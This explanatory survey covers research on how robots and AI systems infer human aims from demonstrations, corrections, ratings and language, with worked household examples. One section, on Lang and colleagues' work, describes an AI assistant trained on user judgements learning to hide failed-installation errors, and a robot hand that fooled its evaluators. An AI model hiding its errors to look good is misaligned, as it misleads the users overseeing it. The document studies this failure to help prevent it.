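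When an action fits several aims, the mental process behind it might help identify the person's actual aim. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. An observer who could see her mental process could tell which, because one version relies on the cards and the other on Bob's manner, but only if the observer already knew which part of the process represents the cards and which represents Bob.

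The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are claims about people's aims or mistakes that observation alone can't establish. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they presumably share many such assumptions. Banning the degenerate explanations in the table wouldn't be enough, because slight variations would take their place. A more useful assumption might be that people's aims change more slowly than their beliefs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) instead studies whether people can learn to express their preferences in the way a chosen model assumes.

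### What people do when they aren't sure

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies inverse decision theory, in which a learner observes a person's yes-or-no decisions and tries to infer how the person weighs one kind of error against the other. With a fairly modest assumption about mistakes, the learner can learn a lot from the right kind of decisions.

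Suppose the parent is deciding whether to throw out leftovers. Wasting good food has a loss of *c*, and keeping spoiled food has a loss of 1 − *c*. If the food is spoiled with probability *q*, throwing it out has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*c*, and keeping it has an expected loss of *q*(1 − *c*). The parent minimizes expected loss by throwing the food out whenever *q* is at least *c*. If the parent starts throwing food out at a 10% chance of spoilage, *c* is 0.1, so keeping spoiled food is nine times as bad as wasting good food.

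With full information, everybody keeps fresh food and throws out rotten food, whatever their *c*. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can recover *c* from such decisions, however many it sees. Borderline cases are the informative ones, because people with different priorities decide them differently. To estimate *c* to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs about

log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

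decisions, where *p* measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the risk of spoilage is spread evenly from 0 to 1, *p* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the learner needs about 740.

The method also tolerates some poor decisions. In Laidlaw and Russell's example, a busy emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack using only blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner is told which measurements the doctor uses, it calculates each patient's risk from those two and needs no more decisions than before. Otherwise, it can still recover *c* under an extra technical condition, but the number of decisions it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

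This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell add the kind of assumption that the earlier argument requires. They assume that the decision-maker may ignore some information but makes the best use of the rest, and always prefers a correct decision to an incorrect one, which rules out an inversion. If the learner assumes only that the decisions are close to the best possible, it can't determine *c* exactly even with unlimited data.

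The learner also has to know the risks as the person perceived them. If the parent throws out food with a 10% risk because its smell makes the risk seem to be 30%, the learner will conclude that *c* is 0.1 when it is 0.3. The theory covers single decisions, not long sequences such as clearing a table.

### Acting on an uncertain aim

The robot often has to act before it knows what the family wants. Suppose it can carry the plates across a rug or go around it. There is a 0.8 probability that the family doesn't mind it crossing the rug, in which case crossing is worth 10. If they do mind, crossing is worth −5. Going around is worth 5 either way.

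A robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut, while one that plans for the worst possibility always takes the detour. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two approaches in a method called BROIL. It starts with a posterior over reward functions and chooses the policy that maximises

λ × average return + (1 − λ) × average return in the worst part of the posterior

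The designer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, and the size of the worst part. If the worst part is the worst fifth, the two routes compare as follows:

| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 5 |
| Worst fifth | −5 | 5 |
| Combined score | 12λ − 5 | 5 |

The robot takes the shortcut once λ exceeds 10/12, or about 0.83. If the worst part is defined as the worst two-fifths instead, the shortcut averages 2.5 over that part, and the robot takes it once λ exceeds about 0.56.

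For tasks with a finite number of states and known dynamics, BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming, because a policy's return under each reward function is a weighted sum of its occupancies. Brown and colleagues report that it solves tasks with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extends the method to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics.

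The best policy may be partly random. Suppose the glasses are equally likely to belong in the dishwasher or the sink, by the robot's estimate. Putting them all in one place gets half of them right on average but none in the worst case. Splitting them at random gets half right either way, so BROIL selects that policy whenever it gives any weight to the worst cases. This avoids complete failure, but half the glasses always end up in the wrong place. Brown and colleagues saw similar hedging in a test where a factory had to choose between replacing machine parts and risking uncertain damage. The policy that maximised average performance never replaced parts, while the most cautious one always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in newer ones.

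The most cautious policy depends on how the designer measures performance. In another test, the demonstrator crossed only white squares on a grid, which left the penalty for red squares unclear. When BROIL measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red. When it measured absolute returns, the most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might also carry a high penalty and the shortcut crossed fewer of them.

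In the grid test, BROIL beat two earlier methods on both the average and the worst 5%. But Brown and colleagues judged all the methods on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised for, so the result shows that the optimisation works, not that the posterior contains the right aim. They say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety. It also can't tell which aim is right if the posterior is split evenly between an aim and its exact opposite. Every policy then averages zero, and the cautious choice achieves nothing under either aim.

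### Asking the demonstrator

The robot could ask instead of hedging. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that predicts what the demonstrator would do and asks for help when its predictions differ. It tries only to act as the demonstrator would, including any mistakes, so it doesn't have to distinguish those mistakes from the demonstrator's aims.

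The imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction *k* of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to hand the decision to the demonstrator.

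Suppose one model predicts that the parent will put a glass in the dishwasher with probability 0.7 and wash it by hand with probability 0.3, while another gives 0.5 to each. The robot uses the dishwasher with probability 0.5, washes by hand with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. In the knife example, the two models make the same predictions at every dinner with the toddler, so the robot doesn't ask. At the first dinner without the toddler, one model gives probability 1 to the knives going first and the other gives it probability 0. The lowest probability for each action is then 0, so the robot always asks.

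If *w* is the true model's prior probability, the imitator keeps that model under consideration forever with probability at least 1 − k/w. As long as it does, it never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the parent would never leave a knife within the toddler's reach, neither will the robot. For events that are merely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, small differences between the imitator and the demonstrator can build up over many steps. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of such an event. The limit approaches zero as the event becomes rarer for the demonstrator, but it falls slowly and rises with the number of steps.

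These guarantees don't require the environment to reset after a mistake. In earlier theory, the learner could start again after each attempt, which isn't possible for a robot that has broken its only set of glasses.

The cost is that someone has to remain available. Requests become rarer over time but may never stop entirely. The expected sum of the cubes of all the asking probabilities is at most

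number of actions × (24/w + 12) / k³

With ten actions, w = 0.001 and k = 0.00001, the true model survives with probability at least 99%, but the limit on the number of questions is about 2.4 × 10²⁰. A robot could ask a question at every step for as long as a family owns it without exceeding that number.

In practice the imitator can learn much faster. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, and the imitator considered about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Clients needed a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of the steps that required a decision. These models included the true one, as the theorems require, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this will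 often be unrealistic when modeling people. They also acknowledge that choosing *k* requires an estimate of *w*, for which they have no general method.

### Behaviour that is good enough

A robot may not need to know exactly how the family weighs its aims if it can do at least as well as the demonstrator on all of them. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) build on Herbert Simon's idea that people facing hard decisions look for an acceptable option rather than the best one. They assume each demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, and train the robot to beat it on every measure that might matter.

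Suppose the costs are minutes taken and loud clatters, and the parent's demonstration took 10 minutes with 4 clatters. A robot that takes 8 minutes with 3 clatters is better however the parent weighs speed against noise. One that takes 5 minutes with 6 clatters may not be acceptable. For each cost, the method calculates

slope × (robot's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1

and replaces negative results with zero. The sum over all the costs is the subdominance. With a slope of 1, it is 0 for the first robot and 3 for the second. The extra 1 makes the robot aim to win by a margin, which helps it do well against new demonstrations. The algorithm, MinSubFI, uses reinforcement learning to reduce the subdominance.

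A policy with a subdominance of zero is acceptable under any non-negative weighting of the costs, even if the weights change from one demonstration to the next. Shah and colleagues also prove a result about new demonstrations for the policy with the lowest subdominance, under certain conditions on the costs. On average, the share of new demonstrations this policy can satisfy is at least the share of training demonstrations it beats by the margin on every cost. Ordinary neural network training may not find this policy.

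The designers have to list the costs and know that less of each is better. This assumption rules out an inversion. A missing cost can make bad behaviour look acceptable, and the experiments may contain an example. The table compares how often a method's behaviour was guaranteed to be acceptable with how often a random demonstration's was. Here, MinSubFI is the version that trains in the environment.

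| Task | Method | Acceptability relative to a random demonstration | Average return | Average return of held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | GAIL | 6.40 | 601 | 858 |
| Hopper | MinSubFI | 1.63 | 1,470 | 858 |
| Walker2d | Behaviour cloning | 8.73 | 526 | 891 |
| Walker2d | MinSubFI | 1.44 | 1,688 | 891 |

GAIL and behaviour cloning had the highest acceptability on these tasks but lower returns than the demonstrations. This is probably because costs add up over time, and an agent that falls early ends the episode while every cost is still low. Similarly, a household robot that stops after one plate is quick and quiet, so the list of costs has to include unfinished work.

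MinSubFI was more consistent than the other methods. On all five simulated tasks, the version in the table was acceptable more often than a random demonstration, though only slightly more often on a moon-landing task. When the researchers trained that version on landings by inexperienced human players, it averaged a return of 193, compared with 173 for the players. GAIL, behaviour cloning and the other rival methods all had negative averages. But the four other versions of MinSubFI did worse than the players, and one averaged −487. The researchers calculated acceptability from the listed costs and didn't ask the players whether they found the robot's landings acceptable.

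## Feedback read through a wrong model of the person

Suppose the parent puts a wine glass in the sink because the dishwasher is locked mid-cycle. A robot that doesn't know about the lock may conclude that wine glasses belong in the sink. It has recorded the parent's action correctly, but its model of the parent includes an option the parent didn't have. A mismatch between a learner's model of how people give feedback and how they really give it is called misspecification.

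### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe most kinds of feedback as choices. The person picks an option *c* from a set of options, and a grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, which has a reward. The probability of picking *c* is

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high values the person always picks the best. If the options are two clips and β is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Other kinds of feedback need more interpretation:

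| Feedback | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every run the person could have shown | That run |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Standing still from now on, or finishing the current plan |
| Praise or blame | Praise, or blame | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any behaviour that obeys it |
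| State of the room | Every state the room could be in | What people must have done to leave it that way |

A robot can use the formula to learn from actions that people didn't intend as feedback. A parent who switches the robot off as it carries a tray towards the stairs prefers stopping it to letting it continue, so the robot can avoid the stairs next time. A spotless carpet beside a worn path suggests that people have deliberately avoided walking on the carpet.

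To use the formula, a designer has to fill in the options, the grounding and β, and people rarely reveal any of them. In the wine glass example, suppose β is 1 and the robot thinks it equally likely that the dishwasher is better than the sink by 2 points and that the sink is better by 2. If the robot assumes both options are open, it expects the parent to use the sink 12% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. Seeing one glass in the sink raises the robot's probability that the sink is better from 50% to 88%, and seeing the same thing on three evenings raises it to 99.8%. A robot that knew about the lock would have stayed at 50%, because a parent with only one option takes it whatever the reward.

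*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error in simulated grids containing lava. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these was long and crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Because of this small mistake, the robot inferred a badly wrong reward function.

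Many such mistakes do no harm. When Freedman and colleagues generated sets of options at random, the median loss was zero for every type of error they tested. They also prove that gains and losses cancel on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one. But the person's choice can also look like the worst option in the assumed set, and the robot then learns nearly the opposite of what the person wants. The robot gets a sign of its mistake only if the person does something it thought impossible, which doesn't happen in the example of the glass in the sink.

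### Doing a task and teaching it

People may also behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Suppose the robot is learning whether it may cross the rug, and it watches the parent walk to the kitchen. Going around is always fine. If crossing is also allowed, a parent who is just walking to the kitchen crosses half the time, while a parent who is trying to teach always crosses, to show it is allowed.

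Now the parent walks around the rug. If the robot assumes the parent is acting naturally, the probability that the rug is forbidden rises from 50% to 67%. If it assumes the parent is teaching, the probability rises to 100%, because a teacher would have crossed an allowed rug. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses a similar example with grass and pavement, and calls the first reading literal and the second pedagogic.

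One way to compare the readings is the squared difference between the robot's probability that crossing is allowed and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. If crossing is allowed half the time, the averages are:

| Parent | Robot's reading | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.06 |
| Acting naturally | Literal | 0.17 |
| Acting naturally | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

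A robot that never watched the parent and always answered 50% would also score 0.25.

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff *U*. Let H₀ be the person acting naturally, H₁ the person teaching, R₀ the literal robot and R₁ the pedagogic one. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first step holds because R₁ is by definition the best response to a teacher. The second holds because the teacher adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as they would by acting naturally. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to someone acting naturally.

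The literal reading is therefore safer in that its worse outcome is at least as good as the pedagogic reading's. The proof doesn't show that the literal reading is better on average. In the rug example, the pedagogic reading has the lower average error if more than 60% of parents are teaching.

#### What real teachers did

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people on Mechanical Turk navigated small grids. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. The other tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them, and they more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles. A program then inferred the reward function from each route.

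As the proof predicts, the pedagogic reading was significantly less accurate on people who weren't teaching than the literal reading was on people who were. The literal reading was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic reading on people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. The first step of the proof rules out this second result only if the robot's model of a teacher is right.

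Some of the teachers apparently didn't teach pedagogically, since the pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. This can't be the whole explanation, because in simulations with the same mix of teachers, the pedagogic reader was still right 90% of the time, more often than the literal reader. The real teachers must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

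The obvious remedy is a model that predicts people better, but a better prediction of behaviour can give a worse inference about aims. Milli and Dragan prove this with an example of nine demonstrations, which could be nine walks through a room by people with one of two aims:

| Route | Times seen, aim A | Times seen, aim B | First model, A and B | Second model, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the wall | 2 | 0 | 2/3 and 0 | 2/3 and 0 |
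| Through the middle | 1 | 2 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Past the window | 0 | 4 | 0 and 2/3 | 0 and 1/3 |

The first model makes the nine walks four times as probable as the second does, mostly because it more accurately predicts how often people with aim B pass the window. This accuracy doesn't help the robot infer aims, since under both models only people with aim B go that way. The three walks through the middle are harder to interpret. For these, the first model leaves the robot at 50–50 between the two aims, while the second makes B more probable, which is correct for two of the three. The first model gives the correct list of aims a probability of 12.5%, and the second gives it 14.8%.

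### What typed messages leave out

Instructions can also be read more or less literally. A robot that never moves obeys "don't go over the rug" perfectly. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. Their formula accounts for this by comparing the instruction with others the person could have given, a way of interpreting messages called pragmatic reasoning.

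Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, tested such readings on unrestricted chat messages. They first paired up 208 people. In each of ten rounds, one person in each pair, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured objects. The other could see what each object was worth and typed feedback afterwards. An object's colour determined whether it was good or bad, and its shape determined by how much. About 63% of rounds contained praise or criticism, 34% descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad", and only 6% statements about what the learner should have done.

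The researchers then built three programs to take the learner's place:

- The literal program measures how positive or negative a message is and works out whether it refers to the robot's last run, to another corner of the screen or to particular colours and shapes. It then adjusts the values of the features involved.
- The pragmatic program adds two assumptions. A neutral mention, such as "pink circles", counts as a recommendation, and any feature that the teacher doesn't mention is probably not worth collecting.
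- A small neural network learns from the human pairs' messages to predict the teacher's values directly.

A further 148 people taught the programs live. The researchers also tested the programs on stored messages from the human pairs. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten rounds:

| Learner | Stored messages | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
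| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Trained network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Person | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic program scored within two points of the human learners, who had the advantage of also seeing their scores after each round. Its extra assumptions helped most with descriptive messages. In a separate test that used only those messages, it scored 58.2 and the literal program scored 40.6.

The apparent conflict with Milli and Dragan's result may arise because the two studies tested different assumptions. Everyone who typed messages was there to teach, so the pragmatic program never had to interpret messages from someone who wasn't. It also made modest assumptions about what people leave out of short messages, and the researchers tuned the strength of those assumptions. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot relied on a detailed theory of how a teacher plans a whole route. A household robot would hear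 plenty of speech that isn't teaching. If a parent mutters "the blue glasses" while looking for them, a pragmatic robot would take it as a recommendation.

### Ratings of something that didn't happen

A person can also give sincere, careful feedback about something that didn't happen. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball.

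*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because a hidden error is harder to fix, while leaving the computer untouched is worth 0. The user sees a log without errors and believes there is a 90% chance that the assistant changed nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. The user therefore values the clean log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, far above the −5 for a visible error. Training on such judgements teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

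Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the learned policy makes people overestimate its results more than the optimal policy would. They also define overjustification, in which the policy gives up some real performance to make a good impression, like a household robot that rattles the plates so that everyone can hear it working. They prove that if a given situation looks the same to the evaluator every time it occurs, a policy trained to look good either is optimal or shows at least one of these faults.

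#### Crediting the rating to what the evaluator believed

A learner that knew what the evaluator believed could avoid the mistake. If an evaluator praises the hand because the ball seems to be in its grip, the learner should conclude that grasping is good, not that hovering in front of the ball is.

Lang and colleagues represent a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a realistic task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use features instead, meaning the properties of behaviour that the evaluator cares about. Each feature has an unknown value to the evaluator, and

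true worth = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value)

rating = sum of (strength the evaluator believes it has × its value)

The learner knows both sets of strengths and the ratings, and solves for the values. Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, in which people rate computer code. Working code is worth 1 point, simplicity adds 2, and a security hole costs 10:

| Code | What it contains | What the evaluator believes | Rating |
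|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 1 |
| B | Works, simple | Works, simple | 3 |
| C | Works, security hole | Works | 1 |
| D | Works, security hole | Works, security hole | −9 |

C has a hidden security hole but gets the same rating as clean code. If the learner has only A, B and C and ignores the evaluator's beliefs, it infers that security holes have a value of zero. If it takes those beliefs into account, it finds that none of the ratings depend on security holes, so their value could be anything, even positive. A learner that picked a positive value would add holes on purpose.

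Adding D solves the problem. The evaluator noticed the hole in D, so a learner with the belief model subtracts 1 from −9 and gets a penalty of −10, even though the evaluator is still wrong about C. A learner without the belief model has two pieces of code with the same contents but ratings of 1 and −9. The penalty that best fits both ratings is −5, half the true penalty.

Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the feature values that leaves all the ratings the same but changes the true worth of some behaviour. It vanishes if the feature strengths of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the strengths that the evaluator believed in. Prior knowledge can also remove it, for example if the designers know that two features have opposite values. (Even with a correct model of the person, demonstrations can leave a reward function ambiguous,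 but here the gap comes from what the evaluator failed to notice.)

For the family's robot, this means people have to recognise each serious kind of failure at least sometimes. If nobody ever notices that a glass is chipped, the robot can't learn from their ratings how much they mind chips. Designers could point out a few chipped glasses and ask for new ratings. The learner also has to know that C has a security hole and that the evaluator missed it. This is a demanding requirement when the evaluator needs help because the work is too hard to check.

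#### A broader model that covers the true one

Nobody knows exactly which features an evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a model other than the true one is good enough. A model covers the true one if, for any values the evaluator might have, some values in the model produce the same ratings and the same true worth.

Suppose the parent thinks only in terms of breakable things, while the robot has separate features for glass and china. The robot can match any value the parent puts on breakable things by giving that value to both features. It also has to predict the parent's beliefs correctly, including when the parent will treat a bowl as breakable. Lang and Forré prove that if a covering model has no ambiguity, any values that fit the ratings give the correct worth for every behaviour, so the robot doesn't have to find out that the parent thinks in terms of breakable things.

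A broader model may need more varied ratings. With the parent's own model, the robot could infer the value of everything breakable from ratings of glasses alone. The robot's broader model has a separate value for china, so the parent has to rate some china too.

Lang and Forré suggest the internal representations of large AI models as a source of broad models. They are encouraged by research on sparse autoencoders, which translate those representations into features that people can understand. Covering requires a simple weighted-sum translation of this kind that also fits the evaluator's beliefs. Their paper is theoretical and leaves open whether a real AI model's features would cover a real person's.

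### When no aim on the list fits

In the cases so far, the learner could represent the person's aim. Suppose instead that the parent pushes the robot's arm sideways to keep hot coffee away from the toddler, but the robot can represent only concerns about speed, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Like the learner in the T-shaped corridor, an ordinary Bayesian learner compares only the aims it can represent, so it will treat the push as evidence about the table or the laptop, even though the parent was concerned with neither.

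In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) let the robot estimate β along with the person's aim, instead of fixing β in advance. If one of the listed aims makes the person's behaviour look sensible, a high β fits best and the robot learns as usual. If the behaviour looks random under every listed aim, a low β fits best. At β = 0, every aim predicts the behaviour equally well, so the robot's beliefs don't change.

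For physical corrections, the robot needs an answer while it is moving, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the force of the push with the smallest force that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (actual force² − smallest force²))

Here *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. Suppose a push lowers the cup a little, and a force of 3 would have been enough. If the parent pushed almost straight down with a force of 3.2, the estimate is about 13 times as high as if the parent pushed mostly sideways with a force of 5. From recorded pushes whose purpose was known, the researchers learned which values of β are typical of explained and unexplained corrections. The robot then changes its weights by

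step size × probability that the correction is explained × change in the features

Older methods always set the middle factor to 1.

Twelve people tried both methods on a robot arm that was carrying a cup. The methods did about equally well in the two tasks where people corrected something on the robot's list. In the two tasks where they corrected something missing from the list, the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour. People also reported less need to undo what the robot had wrongly learned. But they did not rate the new method significantly better at understanding or completing the task, probably because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

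#### What gets ignored, and what gets through

The feedback that a robot can't explain may matter most. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working close to a person may be right to dismiss unexplained corrections and carry on with the task. In the coffee example, the robot would then keep returning to its old path past the toddler. For collaborative tasks, they suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification, which seems the better default whenever a mistake could hurt someone.

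A robot can also discount feedback about something on its list because the person gives it in an unexpected way. When Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate keeping a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's formula rated an immediate drop to the table as the best path, so a single demonstration could look too noisy to identify the aim, although all 12 together did identify it. More demonstrations might not help if the person has a tremor, since their pushes could look inefficient every time, however clear their purpose.

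The robot accepts other feedback that it should reject. The researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a concern that wasn't on the robot's list. From one starting position, the robot correctly reported low confidence. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that those people were protecting the laptop. Paths that ignored the laptop reduced this confidence, so more varied demonstrations can expose the error. A longer list of concerns makes the error harder to detect, because something on the list will usually fit the demonstrations.

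A low β also doesn't distinguish a missing aim from a wrong model of how people choose, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge. A parent who exaggerates a movement to teach may look as random to the robot as one protecting a toddler the robot doesn't know about. Adding aims to the list would help only with the second parent.

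## A proposal to let the interpretation of feedback be corrected too

Bobu and colleagues' robot can detect that a push makes no sense under its formula, but the family can't tell it that the formula is wrong. Most learners have this limit because their designers fix a rule for interpreting people, and feedback can change only what the rule leaves open. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes a learner without a fixed rule, where people could correct its behaviour, the way it interprets their corrections, and the way it learns to interpret them.

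Demski's main example is how children learn a language. The speech they hear contains mistakes, the grammar rules adults teach them have exceptions, and adults sometimes correct a sentence that was right. Nearly every child learns the language anyway, and some eventually use it better than their teachers. Demski uses the term normativity for correct behaviour in this sense, which examples, rules and judgments give evidence about but don't define.

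### Five stars for a pyramid of glasses

Suppose the robot stacks the wine glasses in a pyramid, and the teenager gives it five stars. Before the rating, the robot estimated a 10% chance that the family would like pyramids.

Since no rating is fully reliable, the designers could use a Jeffrey update, in which the robot sets its probability to a chosen value, say 50%, after a five-star rating. But the right probability depends on what else the robot has seen, and if a second person also gives five stars, the rule leaves it at 50%. With virtual evidence, the designers specify only how strong the evidence is. If five stars count 9 to 1 in favour, one rating raises the probability from 10% to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%. Both methods let later evidence outweigh the rating.

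The next day the teenager says, "The five stars were a joke." The remark is about the rating, so a robot that can only add up evidence about pyramids can't use it and has to wait for someone to complain about the glasses.

Demski therefore asks for reinterpretable feedback, in which the learner also has hypotheses about what the feedback meant. If the robot infers that the rating carried no information, its probability returns to 10%. If it infers that people are four times as likely to give joke ratings to things they dislike, the probability falls to about 3%. It might also reinterpret the five stars it got for breaking a jug.

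In Demski's examples, a learner might discover that someone's feedback is worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". Grizou and colleagues' learner also works out what signals mean, but its designers fixed the possible meanings and the method of choosing between them.

### Why the levels never end

The remark about the joke may need interpretation too:

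| Level | What the feedback is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's behaviour | Five stars for the pyramid |
| 2 | How to read ratings | "The five stars were a joke." |
| 3 | How to read remarks about ratings | "She only says that when she's embarrassed." |
| 4 | How to read remarks about those remarks | "Don't listen to me about her when we've been arguing." |

Designers could stop at the second level with a rule to ignore any rating that the person later calls a joke. The rule fails if the teenager liked the pyramid and was embarrassed to admit it. Demski expects every fixed rule to fail in some case, whatever its level. Letting the robot learn the rule helps, but then the designers have to specify how it learns, and they can get that wrong too.

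People can comment on only a few levels of feedback before they lose track, so the learner has to apply what it learns at one level to the others. If it learns from ratings that people who are laughing often don't mean what they say, it can apply this to remarks about ratings, and to remarks about those remarks, even without examples at those levels. A preference for simple explanations is also useful at every level.

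In the comments on Demski's follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), a reader asked why a learner should handle feedback at the sixth level if people can't give any. Demski replied that the learner should reason as if it had received the feedback people would give with better working memories. This takes care, because a learner that simply extrapolates from people's actual feedback might conclude that it should reason badly at high levels, as people do.

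The same reader doubted that designers need all these levels. Training with a simple, fixed formula for people's choices can produce a model whose understanding of people is subtler than the formula. A current chatbot, for example, would probably understand the teenager's remark. But understanding a remark in conversation doesn't undo the rating's effect on the model during training.

### Learning to understand the first correction

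The robot has to understand the remark about the joke to use it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) call this a bootstrapping problem in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They want algorithms to adapt to the ways people give feedback, but an algorithm that can't yet interpret feedback seems unable to learn how to from more feedback.

They suggest starting with feedback that researchers already know how to use, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and using each form to teach the system how to interpret the next. For example, the family could show the robot two readings of a rating, "she liked it" and "she was joking", and pick the right one. Once the robot can recognise jokes, people can use remarks about jokes to teach it something harder. Leike and colleagues also propose that trained systems help people evaluate their successors, but they leave open whether small errors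 would grow from one system to the next.

Under Demski's proposal, the starting point must also be open to correction. If the family's comparisons turn out to be unreliable, the robot should be able to reconsider what it learned from them about jokes.

### Feedback on reasoning

More ratings can't correct every mistake. Suppose the robot comes to believe that its aim is to collect stars, whatever people's reasons for giving them. This belief fits every rating perfectly, including the joke. The designers intended the robot to believe that stars are an imperfect sign of what the family wants, but that belief may fit the ratings less well.

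Demski therefore wants people to be able to criticise the robot's reasoning directly, for example by telling it that stars aren't the goal. *Learning Normativity* calls this process-level feedback. The robot should learn from it to give less probability to similar hypotheses too, because deleting each bad one by hand wouldn't be enough. Suppose the robot gives 20% to each of three versions of the star-collecting hypothesis and 40% to the intended one. If someone deletes one version, rescaling raises the other two to 25% each, although they have the same fault. People must also be able to criticise the part of the robot that learns which hypotheses to reject, so that they can correct its mistakes.

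### Recursive quantilizers

Demski tried to show that a system could satisfy most of these demands in principle. The design builds on the quantilizer, an algorithm that improves on ordinary behaviour without maximising the score. It uses a "safe" distribution of actions, such as those people usually take, and a value function that scores them. It picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of that distribution. If actions from the safe distribution cause a catastrophe with probability *c*, the chosen action does so with probability at most *c/q*. With *c* at 1 in 10,000 and *q* at 10%, the limit is 1 in 1,000, even if the value function is badly wrong.

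A recursive quantilizer chooses between whole question-answering systems instead of single actions. Each system can answer people's questions, propose a value function for judging other systems, and propose a safe distribution from which to draw them. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the ideal version works as follows:

1. People provide the first safe distribution and the first value function, which takes their feedback literally.
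2. The quantilizer uses these to select a new distribution of systems.
3. It draws two of those systems at random, takes a value function from one and a safe distribution from the other, and selects again.
4. It repeats the third step until another round would change nothing.

Because the systems evaluate one another's value functions, a comment at any level becomes evidence about which systems to select. In the first round, the teenager's five stars count as praise. But some of the selected systems may understand speech. When one of them supplies the next value function, it can reinterpret the original feedback and discount the five stars as a joke. People's feedback still shapes every result because it always determines the first round.

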